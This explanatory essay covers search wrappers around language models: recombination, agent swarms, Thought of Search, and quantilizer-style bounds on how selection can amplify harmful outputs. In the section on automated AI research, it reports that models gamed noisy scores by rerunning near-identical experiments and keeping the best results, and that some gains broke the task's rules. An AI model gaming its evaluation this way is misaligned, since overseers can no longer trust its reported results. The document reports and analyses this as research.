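
For example, suppose a solution has two halves that fit together whichever samples they come from. A sample contains a good first half with probability a and, independently, a good second half with probability b, so p = a × b. If the wrapper draws n samples and tries every first half with every second half, its chance of success is

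(1 − (1 − a)^n) × (1 − (1 − b)^n) ≤ n² × p

If a model produces a solution with probability p per sample, the chance that n independent samples include it is at most n × p. If the solution has two halves, and each appears independently in one sample in a thousand, 3,000 samples have a 90% chance of containing both halves somewhere, but only a 0.3% chance of containing them in the same sample.

However, 3,000 first halves and 3,000 second halves make nine million combinations. A script could check them all if each check is quick. Otherwise, the wrapper has to identify good halves before combining them. Splicing also doesn't help if the model writes a good second half only after a good first half, because the two already appear together.

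Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, built a wrapper around this idea. Most of the time it simply extends a partial answer, but it also uses four operators inspired by genetics:

- **Combination** merges the contents of two answers.
- **Deletion** removes one step.
- **Translocation** replaces a step in one answer with a step from another.
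- **Crossover** joins the beginning of one answer to the end of another.

To decide which answers to work on, the wrapper searches backward from the goal. It asks the model to divide the problem into sub-goals, each with its own check, and divides unsolved sub-goals further as the search goes on. The score of an unsolved goal is

α × (result of its own check) + (1 − α) × (average score of its sub-goals)

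When choosing two parents, the wrapper takes the better of their two results on each sub-goal, which favors pairs whose answers succeed at different parts of the problem.

Xu and colleagues give an example from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The question is which record label signed the artist who first recorded the album *Back to Bedlam*. One attempt wrongly answered Atlantic Records. Another found both Atlantic and Custard Records but also ended with a wrong answer. Translocation moved the step that found both labels into the first attempt, which then gave the correct answer, Custard Records. With α = 0.7, as in this experiment, a wrong answer that covers both sub-goals scores 0.3 instead of zero, so the search can still use it.

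### Does extending answers keep a search in a narrow band?

Xu and colleagues also argue that extending answers keeps a search among texts of typical probability, and that splicing can get out. They measure how surprising a text is by its surprisal, −log P(text). In long samples, surprisal per token tends to stay close to its average, for much the same reason that long runs of coin flips come out about half heads. If T is the number of tokens and H the average surprisal of a whole text, the band consists of all texts with

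|−log P(text) − H| ≤ ε × T

Their derivation assumes that uncertainty about the next token never exceeds some limit κ, and that each token provides at least ρ nats of information about the next. If ε is larger than κ, the chance that an ordinary sample falls outside the band shrinks exponentially with its length. Cutting several samples at the same m places and joining segments from different ones raises the average surprisal by at least m × ρ. Some of the spliced texts must leave the band if

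m × ρ > ε × T + log 2

This condition is very hard to meet. If κ is 1 nat and ρ is 2, a 1,000-token text needs more than 500 joins, about one every two tokens, which would produce gibberish. If ρ is no larger than κ, no number of joins is enough. The wrapper's operators usually make only one or two joins, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Xu and colleagues call the argument an intuition, not a formal theory.

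In one measurement, which supports a weaker claim, recombination made unusual texts about three times as common. Researchers sampled 4,000 solutions to MATH500 problems from a small Llama model and defined the typical band as the middle 80% by surprisal per token. About 10% of ordinary extensions were above this band, compared with 33% of direct splices and 27% of rewrites that the model produced when prompted to include a piece of another answer.

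A candidate outside the band is unusual but not necessarily correct, since random characters would always fall outside it. Rare solutions can also lie well inside the band. By the earlier estimate, a typical DeepSeek answer to a MATH500 problem has a surprisal of about 2,400 nats. A step that the model takes only once in a million times would add about 14 nats to an otherwise ordinary answer, while the band Xu and colleagues measured would be about 1,250 nats wide for a text of that length.

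### What recombination achieved

The backward search seems to have mattered most. Xu and colleagues tested the wrapper on logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie, using it to find training examples for a small model that otherwise learned little or nothing from reinforcement learning. With the full wrapper, the model kept improving. Without the four operators it improved less, and without the backward search it did about as well as the ordinary method or worse. The operators therefore helped only when the wrapper could recognize useful partial answers.

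On MuSiQue, ordinary GRPO training failed because 93% of its groups of eight samples contained no success. It lowered a small Llama model's accuracy from 4.0% to 2.1%. With examples from the new wrapper, accuracy rose to 9.1%, compared with 4.3% for Monte Carlo tree search. When a sub-goal check marked a sub-question as covered, the documents contained the answer only about 78% of the time, according to another model.

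These solutions were rare enough to stall ordinary training, but eight failures are weak evidence of how rare they were. The wrapper also took nearly five times as long per training step as ordinary GRPO. Xu and colleagues don't report the natural control, GRPO with more samples per question.

For circle packing, they added the method to ShinkaEvolve and used GPT-5, with three runs of up to $50 each. The average total rose from 2.478 to 2.623, and the best run reached 2.632, just below the human record of 2.634. Results also improved with two open-weight models. But Gideoni and colleagues had reached 2.632 for $20 by sampling independently from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their result gives little reason to think that recombination was needed to reach 2.632, though the comparison isn't controlled, because the models and prompts differed.

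For circle packing, the wrapper showed the model two programs and asked it to write a new one, again without splicing them, because joining two programs line by line rarely gives a working program. Every candidate was therefore a sample from the model under a changed prompt, so the bound for changing prompts applies.

### What a new discovery proves

Nobody knew the value 0.380876 for the overlap problem before TTT-Discover found it. This and the other new bounds refute the claim that language models can't produce anything people don't already know. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, may have meant this when he denied in April 2025 that language models, including those trained to reason, have "the ability to go beyond the humanity's knowledge closure", as PPC Land reported.

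"Closure" can also mean everything that follows logically from what people know. Every provable theorem is then inside the closure, so no proof could be evidence against the claim. But the claim also sets no limit on which theorems a model can prove or how long a search for them would take. According to PPC Land, Kambhampati thinks that going beyond the closure requires a system to act in the real world and learn from it, which is a separate question from whether a search can find an unknown proof.

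A discovery is much weaker evidence that the model rarely samples the solution. It shows that the whole search could succeed, but not that independent samples would have failed. Testing that requires drawing them, and on the overlap problem, 25,600 independent samples also produced a record.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems was to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the search worked.

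The agents all ran the same internal model and worked in groups. They could exchange messages within their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Different groups received different versions of the problem, and some tried to prove that breakdown is impossible while others tried to prove that it happens. The staff also set them easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours.

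In response to that result, the staff moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler solution into their prompts. They later shared each group's most useful ideas with the others and switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the search began. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and check a formal version in Lean.

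This resembles the earlier example of a theorem that becomes much easier once a lemma is in the prompt. The agents produced the Euler solution, but people recognized its value and decided to build on it, so they acted as part of the evaluator. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Some of the ideas may also have come from outside the model. The agents could read stored web pages, and Scientific American credits the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with realizing that the outside force might be enough to make the equations break down.

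The proof shows that a system built on a language model can solve a problem that people had failed to solve for about 90 years. OpenAI does not report how often a single agent or group succeeded, or how the system compared with agents working alone, so it is unclear how rare the proof was under the model. The model, the prompts and the division of labor all changed during the search, so no single value of p describes the whole search.

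A control would be possible but expensive. The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on this problem. If an independent attempt took 100,000 tokens, the same total would allow 1.3 million attempts, and if all of them failed, one could be 95% confident that p is below about one in 430,000. A proof this difficult might need far longer attempts, so the same total would allow fewer of them and give a weaker upper bound on p. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the whole effort, including work on other problems, used 300 billion tokens that would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the control would cost about $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the actual cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars".

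### A method that models failed to rediscover

Search did much worse in a test of AI research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. Neither model had seen the published method, which has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

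GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch AI allowed for its slower training and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

One likely reason for the contrast with mathematics is the computing time needed to check a candidate. In the overlap problem, a program runs for at most ten minutes, and TTT-Discover could test 25,600 of them. Testing a training method requires training a model. If each test took 30 hours of computing time, 3,000 hours would allow only 100 tests, and the search would have less than a 10% chance of finding a method that appears in one proposal out of a thousand.

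The scores were also noisy, and both models exploited this by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best results, although their own records contain the prediction that this would inflate their scores. The best of ten runs with the same true quality will score about 1.5 standard deviations above that quality on average. Noise can also mislead a search without deliberate exploitation. When Gideoni and colleagues searched for better ways to combine several model calls on AIME problems, the winning designs scored lower on re-testing, and a simple majority vote beat them all.

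In separate experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect, models including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also did research without internet access. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful ingredients all resembled published ones.

Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but still fell short of the original result. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and stopped after several failed experiments. Both models could already propose the right approach, but the search failed to make it work, so lacking the idea was only part of the difficulty.

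## Whether a search wrapper around a language model is a general-purpose optimizer

Search wrappers have found new results in mathematics, but they did poorly when the goal was to invent an AI training method. A general-purpose optimizer should find good solutions for many kinds of goals, so this uneven record might be evidence that the wrappers don't qualify. The strength of that evidence depends on how the term is defined and on whether the search or the proposing model contributes more to the results.

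### What makes something an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Hubinger and colleagues had in mind neural networks that learn to search during training, but a wrapper with an evaluator also fits the definition. Even a wrapper that draws two answers and keeps the better one qualifies, so the definition is easy to meet.

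The alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. The search takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves that goal or scores well on it, no matter how the search finds the plan. This definition covers only planning, since a general problem-solver would also have to gather information and carry out its plans.

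In a comment on Wentworth's post, Oliver Sourbut objects that this definition is slightly too broad. It seems to include matrix inversion, which finds the best-fitting line for any set of data points in one calculation, without comparing candidates. Sourbut would keep the word "search" for methods that compare proposals, as a wrapper does.

None of this measures how strong an optimizer is. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a measure in a 2008 essay. Rank all possible outcomes by how well they meet the goal, find the share that are at least as good as the one achieved, and count how many times 1 has to be halved to reach that share:

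optimization power in bits = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

The result depends on how one counts the possible outcomes. In the 24 puzzle, a player who combines two numbers at random on each turn has 36 possible first moves, 18 second moves and 6 third moves, or 3,888 sequences. Four of these give 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), because the puzzle has two 8s and two 3s, so random play succeeds once in 972 tries. The imagined model succeeds once in a million samples. Solving the puzzle therefore takes 9.9 bits relative to random play and 19.9 bits relative to the model. By this measure the model contributes about minus ten bits, because its preference for whole numbers makes it less likely than random play to find the solution.

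### Generating candidates and pruning them

Wentworth wrote the post after finding that many people took "search" to mean "babble and prune", which is generating whole candidate plans and discarding the bad ones. Best-of-n sampling is the purest example of this.

People rarely plan that way. Someone with a busy calendar who needs groceries first looks for a free slot, preferably just before going home so the frozen food won't melt, and then picks a store near wherever they will be. A dozen stores and a hundred possible times make 1,200 combinations, but someone who chooses the time first considers at most 112 options. Each constraint removes a large group of plans before anyone works out the details.

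Classic search programs also work on parts of a plan. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program solves smaller problems, such as how to reach Sacramento. It uses a heuristic, a rough guide to what looks promising, to choose which of these to work on. Wentworth points out that a program can produce heuristics automatically by dropping some of a problem's constraints. If a maze had no walls, the shortest way out would be a straight line, so straight-line distance is a reasonable guide to which passage to try first. That guide also works for other starting points and exits.

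In a reply to a reader, Wentworth says that babbling scales extremely poorly as solutions become a smaller fraction of the possibilities. More exactly, if each sample has probability p of being a solution, finding one takes 1/p samples on average. Wentworth thinks babbling is fine for small subproblems, and that most of the work is in reducing a large problem to small ones.

### Does the search do the work, or the generator?

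Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made the main objection in the comments on Wentworth's earlier post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. That post proposed finding the search process inside a trained network and pointing it at a goal that people want. Shah doubted that such networks would rely much on search, because a system that can do 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but then "most of the action is in which plans were generated".

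This objection looks very strong when we count the bits a wrapper provides. Selecting among a million samples provides at most about twenty bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random text as long as the small DeepSeek model's typical MATH500 answer contains about 95,000 bits of random choices, while the model's own answers contain about 3,500. The model has therefore ruled out about 91,000 bits of alternatives before selection starts. Most of those bits only separate readable mathematics from gibberish, which no one would count as optimization. But even if we start from sensible attempts at a problem, twenty bits of selection are too few to find a solution that needs sixty.

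Shah also argued that efficient searches depend on heuristics made for one goal. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its search could work for any goal, but the rules that make it fast are about winning. Those rules and its tables of solved endgames would be useless if the goal were to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game.

Wentworth replied that dropping constraints can produce new heuristics, and that a search can call itself on subproblems. The second point weakens the twenty-bit argument. When a search solves the parts of a plan separately, the numbers of candidates needed for each part add instead of multiplying, as with step-by-step checks. Ten parts that take about 1,000 candidates each need 10,000 in all, yet the final plan reflects about 100 bits of selection. Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly work like this and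 said the original comment had mainly overlooked recursion, but still expected systems to be tuned to the domains they were trained on, with search playing a smaller role.

Recursion also needs a source of subproblems. Leon Lang noted in the comments that Wentworth leaves open how the search solves each piece, which may involve babbling again. In a wrapper, the language model usually proposes the subproblems, so recursion doesn't help if the model almost never proposes a useful one.

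Sourbut took a middle position in the same discussion, arguing that on any large problem the result depends mostly on the generator. Even AlphaGo benefited from having whole moves as its basic actions, because a few moves could change the game. A program that had to plan every muscle twitch would have a much harder search. But comparing a few hundred times as many plans can still improve the result by a few standard deviations, as long as the evaluator is better than chance.

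If the quality of plans follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is 4.9. A solution with p = 10^-12 is 7 standard deviations above the mean. Selection therefore helps with nearly any goal but soon reaches its limit. Sourbut expects search mainly because new kinds of problems come with no ready-made heuristics. A system has to explore deliberately to learn them, and planning through subproblems is a good way to do that.

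### Giving the same wrapper a new goal

Wentworth's key requirement is that the search be retargetable, meaning that it can be given a different goal without changing anything else. In one sense, a wrapper meets this easily, because its goal is written in the evaluator and the prompt. To make 22 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 instead of 24, a user changes one number in each. The search rule stays the same, but the imagined model would probably need one sample instead of a million, since 3 + 3 + 8 + 8 = 22.

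The reverse can happen too. Suppose a wrapper draws 1,000 samples a second and has a perfect outcome evaluator for each of two goals:

| | Goal with p = 10^-2 | Goal with p = 10^-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples needed on average | 100 | 1 trillion |
| Average waiting time | 0.1 seconds | 32 years |
| Chance of success with a million samples | practically 100% | 0.0001% |
| Step samples needed, if the solution has twelve equally hard steps and a perfect check after each | 18 | 120 |

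Swapping the evaluator changes what the wrapper searches for, but the search time still depends on the model proposing the solutions. When the wrapper can check only finished answers, the harder goal takes ten billion times as long to reach as the easier one. When it can check each step, the harder goal takes only about seven times as long, because the model proposes the right step 10% of the time for the harder goal and 68% for the easier one.

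A good step evaluator makes a wrapper much more general, but it is also the hardest part to replace when the goal changes. A new outcome evaluator may be a single line of code, while a step evaluator is often a trained model. If it learned to recognize progress toward the old goal, it may be as useless for the new one as Stockfish's rules are for collecting pawns. Language models have an advantage over Stockfish because both their proposals and their judgments respond to a new goal described in words, though how well they respond varies from goal to goal.

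Some goals also lack any reliable evaluator. For example, no program checks whether a story is good. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, notes that when Tree of Thoughts writes stories, a language model both guides the search and judges the result. The search then discards drafts for ranking lower, which doesn't mean they were wrong.

### All or nothing, or a matter of degree

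A general-purpose optimizer does not have to solve every problem efficiently, since nothing could. Wentworth rules out this requirement because even solving every problem that has a short description would be NP-hard, which means that no known method could do it in reasonable time. Any method needs about five billion tries on average to open a ten-dial combination lock that gives no feedback, so a wrapper that fails to open it is no less general than other methods.

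The 24 puzzle is a fairer test because other methods solve it easily. It has fewer than 5,000 positions, and a short program can try them all in a fraction of a second. If a wrapper needs a million samples to solve it, the difficulty comes from which proposals the model tends to generate.

There is a case for treating generality as all or nothing, because a system that can break an unfamiliar problem into parts and make its own heuristics can do something that a system with fixed heuristics can't. Wentworth suggests that AI systems might improve suddenly once they acquire this ability. But even people, the usual example of general problem-solvers, are much better at some tasks than others. One commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* observes that people seem far better at climbing mountains than at playing Go, and that they build specialized tools for much of what they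 do badly.

One could measure how general a wrapper is by the share of a broad set of goals it achieves within a given budget. For wrappers that only sample whole answers, this share rises slowly with the number of samples. If the power law that Levi fitted to benchmark problems, with an exponent of 0.35, held for these goals too, reducing failures from 50% to 1% would take about 70,000 times as many samples. Better step evaluators, better prompts or a better model would probably be a more efficient way to make the wrapper more general.

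### What Tree of Thoughts gives up

Ordinary search programs often guarantee soundness and completeness. A sound program returns only actual solutions, and a complete one, such as Levin tree search, eventually finds a solution if one exists. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Thought of Search*, complain that recent methods for planning with language models abandon both properties "for the sake of inefficiency". Tree of Thoughts is one of the best-known of these methods.

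The search is incomplete for several reasons. Sharon estimates the number of possible next thoughts as the vocabulary size raised to the thought's length in tokens. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a ten-token thought, that is 10^50, of which the wrapper samples only a handful. The needed step may not be among them, or beam search may permanently discard it. Asking the model to list several different options can make the problem worse, because models trained to be helpful tend to give a few likely ones.

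Most proofs of completeness also assume that expanding the same position twice gives the same next positions, but a language model may give different ones each time. Monte Carlo tree search partly compensates by sampling again, but its own proofs assume that the estimated values converge, and Sharon warns that they might not.

Plain repeated sampling does better here because, without truncation, almost every solution has some chance of appearing. Tree of Thoughts could get the same guarantee by restarting indefinitely with fresh samples, unless its evaluator rejects a necessary step every time. Unlike an exhaustive search of a finite set of positions, neither method can establish that a problem has no solution.

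### Critics that check, and a model that has to guess

Soundness is easier to restore. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loop in which a language model suggests a whole plan and outside programs, called critics, check it. A critic may report only that the plan failed, or it may list every error. The wrapper combines the reports into a new prompt for the model. If the critics that check correctness are reliable, every plan the loop returns is correct.

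Kambhampati and colleagues say that completeness still depends on whether the model can generate the right candidates. The wrapper can help by varying the prompts it gives the model, and they regard Tree of Thoughts as essentially a way of doing this, with no deeper connection to classical search.

Their results include something close to a retargeting test. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, feedback from a plan checker raised a model's success rate to 82% within 15 rounds. In Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the names of the actions and objects, the same approach reached only about 10%. The disguised problems have the same structure and solutions, so an ordinary planning program does equally well on both versions. The disguise changes only how often the model proposes a workable plan. These models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may handle the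 disguise much better, but a plan checker can't make up for a model whose proposals are never close to a solution.

### Having the model write the search instead

For some kinds of puzzles, Katz and colleagues avoid the problem of rare proposals by asking the model for two short programs instead of a solution. The successor function lists every position reachable in one move, and the goal test checks whether a position is solved. An ordinary search algorithm then uses these programs to look for a solution without calling the model again. Breadth-first search, for example, examines every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on.

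If both programs are correct, the search is sound and complete. On four kinds of problems, it solved every instance with a few calls to the model, while the earlier methods in the comparison needed hundreds of thousands of calls and solved fewer instances.

A human expert had to point out errors in the code, however. Cao, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Thought of Search*, replaced most of this work with tests. Their system, AutoToS, works as follows:

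1. Ask the model for the successor function and the goal test.
2. Run the goal test on positions with known answers. In the 24 puzzle, a single remaining 24 is a solution, but a 24 and a 1 are not.
3. Run breadth-first search on a few examples and look for impossible moves, such as one that doesn't reduce the count of numbers by exactly one.
4. Check that the successor function lists certain moves known to be legal.

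When a test fails, the system describes the error to the model and asks for a corrected version, with at most ten calls for each function. Cao and colleagues ran this five times for each model and problem type. The averages for two of their models were:

| Problem type | GPT-4o, first code | GPT-4o, after feedback | GPT-4o-mini, first code | GPT-4o-mini, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 puzzle | 70% | 100% | 26% | 100% |
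| Blocksworld | 100% | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| Small crosswords | 40% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Sokoban (pushing stones onto targets) | 76% | 93% | 0% | 97% |
| Logical deduction | 100% | 100% | 49% | 100% |

The figures after feedback cover only runs that reached that stage, so they somewhat overstate the results. Still, the number of calls was small. GPT-4o needed 3.4 calls on average for the 24 puzzle, and the resulting code solved more than 1,300 puzzles, or about 400 per call.

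If the imagined model could write a correct successor function even once in a hundred tries, this method would reduce its work on the puzzle with 3, 3, 8 and 8 from a million samples to about a hundred, plus a few thousand steps of ordinary search, which take little compute. The model would be no more likely to generate the solution than before, but it would no longer have to. Making 22 instead would require only a new goal test, with the same successor function.

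### Where ordinary search runs out

The guarantee holds only if the code is correct. Cao and colleagues describe a mistake that two models made in the 24 puzzle when the check for impossible moves was off. After combining two numbers, the code kept only the remaining numbers whose values differed from both. With 3, 3, 8 and 8, combining a 3 and an 8 would therefore discard the other 3 and 8. The program would multiply the first pair, be left with only 24, and report success after using half the numbers. It would also miss the real solution, which starts by dividing an 8 by a 3 and needs the other two numbers later.

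In that case the later feedback fixed the mistake, but tests can miss one. For Sokoban, Llama 3.1 70B wrote code that let stones move onto squares occupied by other stones. Without the check for impossible moves, the code passed every test but solved none of the problems. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that passing all the tests doesn't guarantee soundness or completeness. People still have to supply the tests and decide how to represent a position.

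A bigger limit is the number of positions. In the 24 puzzle, n numbers contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair gives up to six results. If T(n) is the number of positions that a search starting from n numbers may have to visit, then

T(n) = 1 + 3n(n − 1) × T(n − 1), with T(1) = 1

This gives 4,573 positions for four numbers, about 274,000 for five and 24.7 million for six. *Thought of Search*, a web page about the project by Cao, Katz and colleagues, gives similar figures for four and six numbers. Its figure of 27,000 for five seems to be missing a digit. According to the page, about 32 numbers give more positions than there are particles in the known universe. Breadth-first search is still complete at that size, but in practice it would never finish. The Sokoban tests avoided this difficulty by using only 11 problems, each of which took a simple planner less than five seconds to solve.

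Larger problems need heuristics, which language models can also help write. Sharon mentions work by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp in which models wrote heuristic functions as code. But all twelve language-model searches in Sharon's own comparison relied on learned estimates rather than heuristics computed from an explicit model of the problem. Learned estimates lack the guarantees that make classical algorithms attractive.

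Many goals also have no useful successor function. A program could search for a formal proof by trying every permitted inference in order. It would eventually find any proof that exists, but the number of possibilities grows so quickly that in practice it would find only very short ones. A program that searched for a better training method by trying every possible edit to a program would have the same problem. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that ordinary solvers are far more efficient where they apply, but favor language-model proposals because they can address problems that no formal planning language describes. A language model therefore makes search possible for more kinds of goals, but when only a language model can address a goal, finding rare solutions again takes a lot of computation.

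### The same limit applied to harm

If the proposing model determines most of what a search can find, it also limits the damage that a bad evaluator can do. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a cautious kind of AI system, called a quantilizer, based on this idea. It starts from a distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as those a human might take. It ranks the actions by how useful they seem and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. Each action is therefore at most 1/q times as likely as it was at the start.

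Best-of-n has a similar cap, since no answer becomes more than n times likelier. Let c(y) be the harm that an answer y would do, which is zero or more, and π(y) its probability in a single sample. Then

expected harm of best-of-n = Σ P(best-of-n returns y) × c(y) ≤ Σ n × π(y) × c(y) = n × expected harm of one sample

Best-of-n sampling makes a harmful answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample. If one sample in a million is harmful, best-of-100 returns something harmful at most once in 10,000 times, even if the evaluator always prefers harmful answers. This holds even if nobody has defined harm in advance. The limit applies to the total probability of all harmful answers, so rewording a harmful plan in a thousand ways doesn't get around it. For a quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction q of the model's outputs, the factor is 1/q instead of n.

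Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest expected score of any method that meets this limit for every possible measure of harm. Its advantage over best-of-n is modest: with a cap of 100, a quantilizer's choice is on average at the 99.5th percentile of the distribution, compared with the 99th for the best of 100 samples.

The guarantee has a direct cost, because under the same cap a brilliant answer can't become more than 100 times likelier either.

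### How step-by-step search weakens the guarantee

Choosing once among n candidates can multiply an outcome's probability by at most n. Choosing among n candidates at each of H steps raises that cap to as much as n^H, or about 9.8 million for five candidates and ten steps. With twenty candidates, the cap is about 10^13, which is too loose to usefully bound the chance of harm unless the model's own chance of causing it is below one in ten trillion.

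How much the weaker limit matters depends on how the harm comes about. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, each of which the model writes about 13% of the time. A single sample contains the whole plan about once in a billion times. If a faulty step evaluator favors this plan, and the wrapper draws several candidates for each step, the chance of getting the whole plan rises quickly:

| Method | Chance of returning the harmful plan |
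|---|---|
| One sample | 1 in a billion |
| Best of 20 whole answers | at most 1 in 50 million |
| 5 candidates at each step | about 1 in 1,300 |
| 20 candidates at each step | about 1 in 2 |

The last method, which draws 20 candidates per step, generates only as much text as picking the best of 20 whole answers. But if one of the ten steps contains all the harm and has a probability of one in a billion, while the other nine are harmless and certain, the method raises the chance only to about one in 50 million. Search by steps is dangerous when a harmful plan is very unlikely as a whole but consists of fairly ordinary steps, because those are the plans it is good at finding.

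The weaker limit also makes safety harder to test. With best-of-100, the chance of harm stays below one in 10,000 if the model causes harm less than once in a million samples. About three million harmless samples would establish that rate with 95% confidence. For a search with five candidates at each of ten steps, the same assurance would take about 300 billion harmless samples.

The cap is also relative to the model's answers to a particular prompt, so if the wrapper writes new prompts during the search, the model has to be safe under all of them. If the wrapper trains the model during the search, as TTT-Discover does, measurements of the original model no longer establish the cap.

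A wrapper could limit the overall increase in a solution's probability to a factor of 100 over ten steps by making no choice more than about 1.58 times likelier at any step, since 1.58^10 is roughly 100. Even picking the better of two candidates can exceed that per-step limit. Under the overall limit, the ten-step problem with p = 10^-10 would have at most a one in 100 million chance of being solved in each run, however good the evaluator was.
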